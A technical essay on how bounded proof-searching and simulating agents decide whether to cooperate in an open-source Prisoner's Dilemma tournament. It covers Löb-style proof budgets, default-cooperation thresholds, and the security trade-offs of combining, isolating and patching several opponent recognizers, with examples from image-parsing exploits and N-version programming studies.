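Contrarian has to run a search as long as CupodBot's, so neither program would finish with a realistic k. A defector can use less computation by padding its source with a comment of more than k characters. If the statement to be proved includes the opponent's full source, the comment makes that statement longer than k characters. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is never shorter than the statement it proves, so no proof about the padded program fits the budget of k characters.

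*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes a proof-searching program whose budget grows with the length of the opponent's source. Giving CupodBot such a budget would let it catch the padded defector, but it would also let opponents increase the inspector's budget and workload by writing longer programs. The inspector therefore needs a maximum source length, with its default applied to anything longer. A short defector can still avoid detection by using a long calculation, as the previous section described.

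### When both searches fail

Swapping C and D throughout DupocBot's program gives CupodBot with the same budget. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they left this as an open problem.

DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images with cooperation and defection swapped, but the swap doesn't extend to the proof checker. If the checker represents C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof about cooperation might be slightly shorter than the matching proof about defection, so one search could succeed while the other failed. Symmetry therefore doesn't prove that the two programs must take opposite actions. If it did, DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, because DupocBot's unexploitability rules out the reverse.

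Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system they designed to be symmetrical. It adds two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The result follows in three steps:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Exchanging the symbols turns each claim into the other, so the searches either both succeed or both fail.
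2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have found a proof of something false, which is impossible in a sound system.
3. Both searches therefore fail, and both programs use their defaults. DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0.

This holds for any k that both programs share. A CupodBot with a far larger budget could verify DupocBot's whole failed search, prove that DupocBot defects, and defect as well.

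The match also shows that failing open makes a program hard to recognize as a cooperator. To prove that CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot has to prove that CupodBot's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues connect the length of such proofs to an open question in logic: how many characters does a proof system need to prove that it contains no contradiction provable in n characters or fewer? Logicians know that it needs at least some fixed positive power of n, but not whether about n characters are enough. Because this question is open, 9 of the 78 pairings they analysed have no settled outcome.

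### Choosing a default

Suppose a share q of unanswered inspections involve slow conditional cooperators, and the rest involve defectors. Cooperating by default earns 3 against the cooperators and 0 against the defectors, for an average of 3q. Defecting earns 1 against both. Cooperation therefore pays only if

3q > 1, or q > 1/3.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. It is 1/2 with the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem*, where mutual cooperation earns only 2. It also rises if some of the slow programs would cooperate whatever the inspector did, because defecting against those programs earns 5.

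The value of q changes once opponents know the rule. Suppose 100 opponents consist of 80 conditional cooperators that the inspector recognizes quickly, 12 slow conditional cooperators, and 8 slow defectors. Here q = 12/20 = 0.6, so failing open looks right. It earns the inspector an average of 2.76 over all 100 opponents, compared with 2.60 for failing closed.

But the slow defectors get 5 each, while the quick cooperators get 3. Once 16 programmers have switched from quick cooperators to slow defectors, there are 24 slow defectors, q has fallen to 1/3, and the inspector's average is down to 2.28. If all 80 switch, the average falls to 0.36.

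Failing closed has the opposite effect. Slow defectors get 1, so their authors would do better to submit programs that the inspector can recognize as cooperators. If all eight switch, the inspector's average rises from 2.60 to 2.76, which is what failing open earned before anyone reacted.

An inspector that keeps re-estimating q can switch back and forth between failing open and failing closed. When it fails closed, the slow defectors disappear, q rises above 1/3, and the formula recommends failing open again. It is better to choose a default based on the opponents it will attract, which may differ from the ones the inspector meets now.

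A random default is a possible compromise. If the inspector cooperates with probability 0.4 when it has no answer, a slow defector expects 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Open cooperation earns 3, so programmers who write quick cooperators have no reason to switch to slow defectors. If a slow cooperator copies one simulated run of the inspector, it also cooperates with probability 0.4, and each side expects 2.04. With 88 quick cooperators and 12 slow ones, the inspector averages about 2.88, compared with 2.76 for failing closed.

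However, the slow programs can raise their payoff from 2.04 to 2.6 by defecting. If all 12 do, the inspector's average falls to about 2.71. The random default therefore helps only if enough slow programs are honest for some reason other than payoff, for instance because they are old institutions that can't easily change their rules.

### Why the budget can't be tiny

DupocBot defects against its own copy when its inspection budget is too small, for reasons explained by a bounded version of Löb's theorem. This limits how far the budget can be cut to save compute and give attackers less to exploit.

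Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let □ₙp(k) mean "p(k) has a proof of at most n characters". Let f be a computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k above some k₁,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a threshold k₂ such that the system can prove p(k) for every k > k₂.

For two DupocBots, p(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. The condition holds because if a proof of p(k) with at most k characters exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. So both copies cooperate for every k above the threshold.

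The threshold comes from the lengths of the proofs involved:

1. Choose a limit g(k) well below k, and construct a sentence ψ that means "if ψ has a proof of at most g(k) characters, the two programs cooperate".
2. Suppose ψ has such a proof. A somewhat longer proof can then confirm that it does. Together, these give a proof that the programs cooperate, and for large k this proof has at most k characters.
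3. Both programs would find that proof and cooperate. So ψ is true, and the argument so far proves it.
4. That proof of ψ consists of a fixed argument plus the digits of k. For large k it has fewer than g(k) characters, so the condition in ψ is met and the programs cooperate.

When the characters needed to check a proof are proportional to the proof's length, the overhead grows roughly with the number of digits in k, while the budget grows with k. The budget therefore eventually becomes large enough, but the theorem guarantees nothing below that point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* also proves that two programs with different code and budgets cooperate, provided both budgets are above a threshold and each allows extra length for a longer opponent.

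Neither Critch and colleagues nor Duclaux and colleagues say how large the threshold is in practice. The main uncertainty is in step 2, where one proof has to confirm another. Critch and colleagues assume that this multiplies the proof length by at most a constant, which they don't estimate. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit for their system, a polynomial of degree 16.

That limit is weak. In a rough calculation with every constant set to 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ must be less than k, which is true only when k is above about 3 × 10³² characters. No computer could store a proof of that length. But the figure comes from a cautious estimate, and the shortest real proof could be far shorter. Critch and colleagues list two related open problems: tracking proof lengths through arguments of this kind, and extending an existing program, which predicts matches between agents with unlimited budgets,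 to report the k that each match requires.

The search can be short even when k is large. The theorem requires DupocBot to find a proof whenever one exists within its limit, but it can check candidates in any order. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the known proof first, they cooperate in a tiny fraction of a second. Programs with different code need different proofs, so this works best when players agree on a standard design.

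If DupocBot also stops searching after 10 seconds, it might miss a proof of at most k characters, so the theorem's condition no longer follows from its code. The author has to prove the condition again for the shortened search, which is only possible if the time limit can be expressed in a proof.

### Ways to measure the work

| Method | Same result on every machine? | What it fails to limit |
|---|---|---|
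| Wall-clock time | No | Memory |
| Step count | Yes | The cost of a single step, and memory |
| Gas | Yes, if everyone uses the same prices | Operations with prices that are too low |
| Memory quota | Only if it counts data in standard units | Time |
| Language in which every program terminates | Yes | How long a program takes to terminate |

**Wall-clock time** is a poor basis for a decision, even though it is what users care about. With a 10-second limit, an inspection that takes 9.8 seconds on its author's computer may take 10.3 on the organizer's, which changes the program's action. In 2013 the organizer had Scheme clear unused memory before each run to make the timing more consistent. A simulator can also falsify the clock. One participant pointed out that a simulated clock could run 100 times too fast, so a program with a 10-second limit would stop after a tenth of a second and the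 simulator could run it 100 times.

**Step counts** are the same on every machine, and a proof can refer to them, but deciding what counts as a step is difficult. If multiplication is one step whatever the size of the numbers, a program can square a 64-bit number 40 times in 40 steps and produce a result that fills about 9 terabytes.

Ethereum deals with this by charging for computation in units called **gas**, with a separate price for each operation. Memory also costs gas, at a rate that rises as a program uses more. When a transaction runs out of gas, Ethereum undoes its changes but keeps the fee, so stalling costs the sender money. The prices have to reflect the work each operation requires, however. In 2016 attackers slowed the network with an operation that used little gas but required slow reads from disk, and Ethereum's developers raised its price from 20 to 700 gas. Programs can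 also read how much gas they have left, which could reveal a simulation unless the simulator supplies the same figure the program would see in the match.

A memory quota works only alongside a time limit. A program that counts from 0 to the largest 64-bit number needs only 8 bytes for its counter, but at a billion steps a second it takes about 585 years.

**Terminating languages** remove the need to prove that an opponent halts, which makes claims about it simpler. They don't guarantee that it halts soon, as the Ackermann function shows. It helps more to require every loop to state a fixed maximum number of repetitions, because the inspector can then calculate a worst case before running anything. Three nested loops of up to 1,000 repetitions each run their innermost instructions at most a billion times. But the worst case may be much longer than the actual run, so the inspector will reject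 some opponents that would have finished in time.

A program can sensibly base the decision on steps or gas and use a clock only as an emergency stop. It also has to stop inspecting early enough to return its default.

### Letting the opponent supply the proof

Checking a proof is much cheaper than finding one. If the proof spells out every step, checking takes time roughly proportional to its length. George Necula used this difference in proof-carrying code, which he developed in the 1990s so that an operating system could run a stranger's program without checking each memory access as it happened. It works as follows:

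1. The receiver publishes the safety rules.
2. The program's author supplies the program and a proof that it obeys them.
3. The receiver works out from the program itself exactly what the proof must show.
4. The receiver checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rules.

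CertificateBot applies the same idea to cooperation. It can measure a proof's length before reading it and defect immediately if the proof is missing or too long. Like DupocBot, it must also limit the steps it takes to check a proof, but it rejects a plain defector almost immediately, without DupocBot's full search. However, attackers can send CertificateBot proofs designed to exploit bugs in its proof checker.

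Two CertificateBots have trouble cooperating with each other. Each cooperates only if the proof it receives is valid, so a proof that one of them cooperates must show that a particular proof passes the check. If both players supply the same proof, that proof must show that it is itself valid. Critch and colleagues leave open whether such a self-referential proof could be used to prove Löb's theorem.

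Treating the opponent's proof as a hint avoids the problem:

```
def HintedDupocBot(k, opponent_source, hint):
    claim = "the opponent cooperates with HintedDupocBot(k),
             whatever hint the opponent receives"
    if hint has at most k characters:
        if proof_checker(opponent_source, hint, claim):
            return C
    for s in all strings of at most k characters:
        if proof_checker(opponent_source, s, claim):
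            return C
    return D
```

If a proof of at most k characters exists, this program cooperates whatever hint it gets, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies. When two copies meet, each player supplies the proof, so neither program has to search.

When HintedDupocBot plays a defector, it searches until the organizer stops it, and under the 2013 rules it then gets 0 instead of 1. A time limit inside the program would prevent this loss, but the programmer would have to prove the theorem's condition again. The claim also sets no deadline, so an opponent that would cooperate after a thousand years satisfies it, and HintedDupocBot would get 0 against that opponent too. The 2013 rules give nobody a reason to submit such a program, since a program that times out against a cooperator gets 3, the same as for cooperating.

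When opponents can attach proofs, a missing proof becomes stronger evidence of defection. In the earlier example, the inspector got no answer for 12 slow cooperators and 8 slow defectors. If 10 of those cooperators come with valid proofs, only 2 of the 10 remaining unanswered cases are cooperators. This lowers q from 0.6 to 0.2, which is below 1/3, so the inspector should fail closed even if no opponent reacts to its rule.

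## How the risks add up when an agent has several recognizers

Some cooperators can't attach a proof, and text comparison works only for programs that someone has already approved. An author who wants to cooperate with more opponents can give an agent several recognizers:

```
def AnyBot(opponent_source, proof_text):
    if text_is_approved(opponent_source):
        return C
    if proof_is_valid(opponent_source, proof_text):
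        return C
    if simulation_returns_C(opponent_source):
        return C
    return D
```

AnyBot cooperates if any one of its recognizers accepts the opponent. This lets honest opponents choose the test that suits them, but it also means an attacker needs to fool only the weakest recognizer.

Suppose an attacker knows a usable flaw in the text comparison with probability 2%, in the proof checker with probability 5% and in the simulator with probability 10%, all independently. AnyBot is safe only if the attacker knows none of them, which has probability

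0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.838.

So the attacker can fool AnyBot with probability 16.2%. A perfect text comparison would lower this only to 14.5%, whereas halving the simulator's risk would lower it to 11.6%.

Apple's ImageIO library has a similar structure. Groß (2020) found that it had about 25 readers, one for each image format, and that each reader used a short test to recognize its files. The JPEG test checked three bytes. Messaging apps passed incoming images to the library before the user did anything. Groß fed it altered images for several weeks and found memory errors in several readers, including those for formats rarely sent in chats.

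Attackers later used this variety. iMessage used ImageIO to copy animated GIFs, but ImageIO ignored the file's extension and guessed the format, so a file with a false GIF extension could reach more than 20 image decoders (Beer and Groß, 2021). According to Candid.Technology, the spyware company NSO Group used this trick to deliver a malicious PDF.

The list of readers also kept growing. *ImageIO is Apple's Framework that handles image parsing* (r00tkitsmm, 2024) reports three that were not on Groß's list, including one for WebP images. Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes another NSO attack, which exploited a flaw in WebP decoding to get in.

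### Requiring recognizers to agree

If AnyBot instead required all three recognizers to accept, an attacker would need a flaw in each, and the probability would fall to 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.01%. But any one recognizer could then reject an honest opponent.

The table compares the rules, assuming that each recognizer independently rejects 30% of honest cooperators and that opponents are split evenly between conditional cooperators and defectors who exploit any flaw they know. In the last column, the cooperators exploit known flaws too.

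| Rule | Attacker can fool the agent | Honest cooperators rejected | Average payoff if cooperators stay honest | Average payoff if they also exploit flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one accepts | 16.2% | 2.7% | 1.89 | 1.65 |
| Two of three accept | 0.8% | 21.6% | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| All three accept | 0.01% | 65.7% | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Accepting on any one verdict is best if cooperators stay honest, but requiring two verdicts is better if they don't.

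Requiring agreement is practical only between recognizers that can accept the same opponents. Text comparison accepts only approved programs, so an agent that always required a text match would reject every other program. Two proof checkers reading the same proof are a better match. If their flaws are independent, requiring both to accept lowers the proof-related risk from 5% to 0.25%. AnyBot's total risk would still be 12.0%, because an attacker could exploit the simulator instead.

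*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a railway signalling system around Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This suits a railway because an unnecessary red signal delays a train, while a wrong green one may cause a collision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a false rejection does more direct harm than a false acceptance, losing 2 points instead of 1. The case for requiring recognizers to agree therefore depends on how many opponents will exploit a flaw.

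### Separately written programs make the same mistakes

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, working separately, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, they ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

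Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults were mistakes about geometry. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. Programs from both universities shared faults even though the programmers had worked separately.

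Some supporters of the method disputed the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and got a similar result, reported in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The programs came from different models and used three programming languages, but many computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

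Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. That average matters if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses the input and needs only one that works. The gain was smaller by that measure, as 44% of the single programs and 32% of the groups failed on at least one of the million inputs.

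Attackers also tend to try unusual inputs, where failures overlap even more. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve language models, most of them well behind the current best. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Majority voting helped less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Combining different models helped more than changing the programming language or the prompt, but no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

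Overlapping flaws affect the two acceptance rules in opposite ways. In the extreme case, an attacker who can fool the text comparison can always fool the proof checker too, and one who can fool the proof checker can always fool the simulator. If the agent accepts on any one verdict, its risk then falls from 16.2% to 10%, because every attacker who can fool any of the three can fool the simulator. If it requires all three verdicts, its risk rises from 0.01% to 2%.

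An agent's author can't simply measure which case applies. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Testing on random inputs is even less informative when an attacker searches for rare ones.

### When another recognizer is worth adding

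A new recognizer changes the agent's payoff in three ways. Each change below is a share of all opponents:

- A share g are conditional cooperators whom the agent used to reject. It now gets 3 from each instead of 1, a gain of 2.
- A share a are defectors who exploit the new recognizer. The agent gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1.
- A share m are existing partners who stop cooperating and exploit it too. The agent gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3.

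The recognizer is therefore worth adding if

2g > a + 3m.

With g = 0.10, a = 0.05 and m = 0.05, both sides equal 0.20 and the agent breaks even, so twice as many new partners as defecting old ones is not enough for a net gain. If inspection with the new recognizer uses time and memory worth c points per match, the right-hand side also includes c.

Only partners whom every existing recognizer rejects count towards g, so a second recognizer for the same kind of opponent looks useless by this measure. It may still let the agent keep cooperating with those opponents if the first recognizer has to be switched off.

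Browser designers face a similar decision about which functions to offer websites. *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate* (Snyder, Taylor and Kanich, 2017) compared 74 groups of functions by how many websites needed each one and how many vulnerabilities had been found in it. Fewer than 1% of sites needed WebGL, which draws 3D graphics, but people had found 22 serious vulnerabilities in it since 2010. A group that handles events such as mouse clicks was needed by 34% of sites and had none.

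Blocking the 15 groups in the cautious configuration removed code behind 52% of the known vulnerabilities and broke about 7% of popular sites. Blocking 30 more raised these figures to 72% and 16%, so the later removals gave less protection for each site they broke. Past vulnerabilities are only a rough guide to future ones, and testers spent only a minute on each site, without logging in. An agent's author has even less evidence, because nobody has comparable records for recognizers.

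Groß suggests that a messaging app could accept only a handful of formats and have the sender's app convert everything else, so that it doesn't lose every sender who uses other formats. In a program game, an agent's author could likewise publish one or two accepted kinds of evidence and leave opponents to supply them. Opponents would then have to spend time converting their evidence, and the agent would lose the chance to cooperate with those who can't.

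### What changes when a flaw becomes public

While a flaw is secret, few partners can exploit it. Once someone publishes an attack that others can copy, any partner can switch to it and get 5 instead of 3, so m can jump from nearly 0 to the agent's entire share of partners.

Suppose 60% of an agent's opponents are partners, and a new recognizer raises that to 70%. The agent's average payoff rises from 2.2 to 2.4. If every opponent then exploits a flaw in the new recognizer, the average falls to 0. Each exploited match loses 2.2 points compared with never having added the recognizer, which cancels the gain from 11 matches without exploitation. If the agent plays at a steady rate and takes a week to respond, it needs 77 days without exploitation to make up the loss.

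A flaw in a shared library exposes every agent that uses it at once. If 100 agents use separate, independent proof checkers, each with a 2% chance of a publicly known flaw, about two agents are vulnerable on average. If they all share one such checker, the average is the same, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 are vulnerable. Attackers also gain more from finding a flaw in a shared checker, since the same exploit works against every agent. But more people have a reason to look for bugs in a shared checker, and one patch can fix all the copies.

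That patch may take years to reach everyone. In 2020 researchers disclosed Ripple20, a set of flaws in networking software that was over 20 years old. Ali and colleagues note that the software ran in hundreds of millions of devices, including medical and power equipment, and that such devices are hard to find and update. Even large companies can fall behind. Groß found a crash in Apple's copy of an open-source image library that he couldn't reproduce in the library itself, possibly because Apple was still using an older version.

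### How one recognizer can interfere with another

The 16.2% figure treats AnyBot's recognizers as separate, but they run inside one program, where they share memory, time and the opponent's source.

An opponent that takes over the simulator may be able to overwrite the other recognizers' verdicts. This is especially damaging to an agent that requires its recognizers to agree. Suppose half of the simulator's 10% risk comes from flaws that allow a takeover. The opponent can then forge all three verdicts with probability 5%, which is 500 times the 0.01% calculated earlier.

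To prevent this, the agent can run each recognizer in a separate process that returns a single bit, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The main program treats anything else as a rejection. An attacker who takes over one recognizer then controls only that recognizer's verdict, as long as the processes stay separated. AnyBot would still cooperate, because it needs only one acceptance, but its private data and later matches would be safer.

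Separate processes take time to start and need their own memory. If the only output is a single bit, an honest opponent may also never learn that its proof failed because of a small formatting error. Some software doesn't offer the option of separation. Groß noticed that ImageIO could decode certain formats in a separate process, but found no public setting that let an app request this.

A slow recognizer can use up the time that the others need. If the simulator runs first and takes the whole 10 seconds, AnyBot never checks the valid proof that came with the opponent's program. Separate quotas solve this. For example, AnyBot could allow 1 second for text comparison, 3 for proof checking and 5 for simulation, leaving 1 second to return an answer. Each recognizer also needs its own memory limit. But with fixed quotas, AnyBot will reject an opponent that needs 6 seconds of simulation, even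 if the first two recognizers finished immediately. Passing unused time to later recognizers prevents some of these rejections.

Running the fastest tests first saves time. Suppose the three tests take 1 millisecond, half a second and 5 seconds. If half of all opponents pass the first test and another 30% pass the second, the average inspection takes about 1.25 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for running all three. Inspecting a defector still takes the full 5.5 seconds, because defectors normally fail every test. The order doesn't reduce the 16.2% risk, since an attacker can fail the early tests and go on to the weakest one.

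Recognizers that parse the source separately may also interpret it differently, as the parsers in iOS did. The remedy is to parse the source once with a strict parser, ideally the game's own, and give every recognizer the same read-only result.

Sharing one parser among an agent's recognizers leaves fewer places to attack. If each parser has an independent 2% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that an attacker can find at least one is 5.9% with three separate parsers and 2% with a shared one. But if the agent requires its recognizers to agree, a shared parser is a single point of failure, because one parsing error can cause all of them to be wrong.

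Sharing the parser also avoids repeated work. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, J Peter Brady and Sean Smith noted that checking input at every step slows programs down and discourages developers from doing it. Their tool finds the places where a program has changed its data and needs to check it again.

Strict parsing can turn away honest opponents. Signed PDFs pose a similar problem. Ali and colleagues describe an attack in which someone prepares a PDF so that its visible content can change after signing while the signature still appears valid. A viewer could stop this by rejecting every document changed after signing, but it would also reject an approved form that someone later filled in.

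### Patching or withdrawing a flawed recognizer

When an owner learns of a flaw, the quickest response is usually to withdraw the recognizer and restore it after a repair. In the example with 60% existing partners and 10% new ones, withdrawal lowers the average payoff from 2.4 to 2.2. At 1,000 matches a day, that is 200 points of lost cooperation per day. If u is the probability that everyone is exploiting the flaw, keeping the recognizer earns 2.4(1 − u), so withdrawal is better when

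2.2 > 2.4(1 − u), or u > 1/12.

An owner should therefore withdraw this recognizer if the chance of full exploitation is above about 8%. The threshold would be higher if more partners depended on the recognizer.

According to Candid.Technology, Apple fixed the flaw behind the false GIFs on 13 September 2021 and limited the formats that ImageIO would parse about six weeks later. The later change reduced what an attacker could reach through any other flaws.

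An agent that withdraws a recognizer has to put a definite rejection in its place. Snyder and colleagues blocked browser functions by replacing them with harmless substitutes, so that websites would keep running. They did not block the cryptographic functions, because a substitute for the random-number function could have returned an empty value where a site expected a secret one. An agent would have a similar problem if later code treated a missing verdict as acceptance.

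An owner might want a remote switch to disable recognizers in an emergency. If the switch can only disable them, someone who hijacks it can cause false rejections but not false acceptances. However, the switch also makes the agent's action depend on something outside its source code, so an opponent can no longer prove that the agent will cooperate. In a game that forbids outside input, the owner has to submit a new version instead.

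A patch can interrupt cooperation because it changes the program's text. When half of all CliqueBots have installed a patch, half of the matches between them pair different versions, which defect against each other. Over a steady rollout, this happens in a third of matches on average. Partners that proved they cooperate with the old version may also need new proofs.

Having several recognizers can make it easier for an agent to switch to a new version. The new version can put the old version's text on its approved list and attach a short proof that it cooperates with the old version. The old version's proof checker accepts the proof, so the two cooperate despite their different texts. This works even if the checker has a soundness bug, provided it still accepts valid proofs.

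Players can also call a checker that the organizer maintains instead of including one in their own programs. The organizer can then patch it without changing anyone's source code, but any flaw in it affects every player who uses it.
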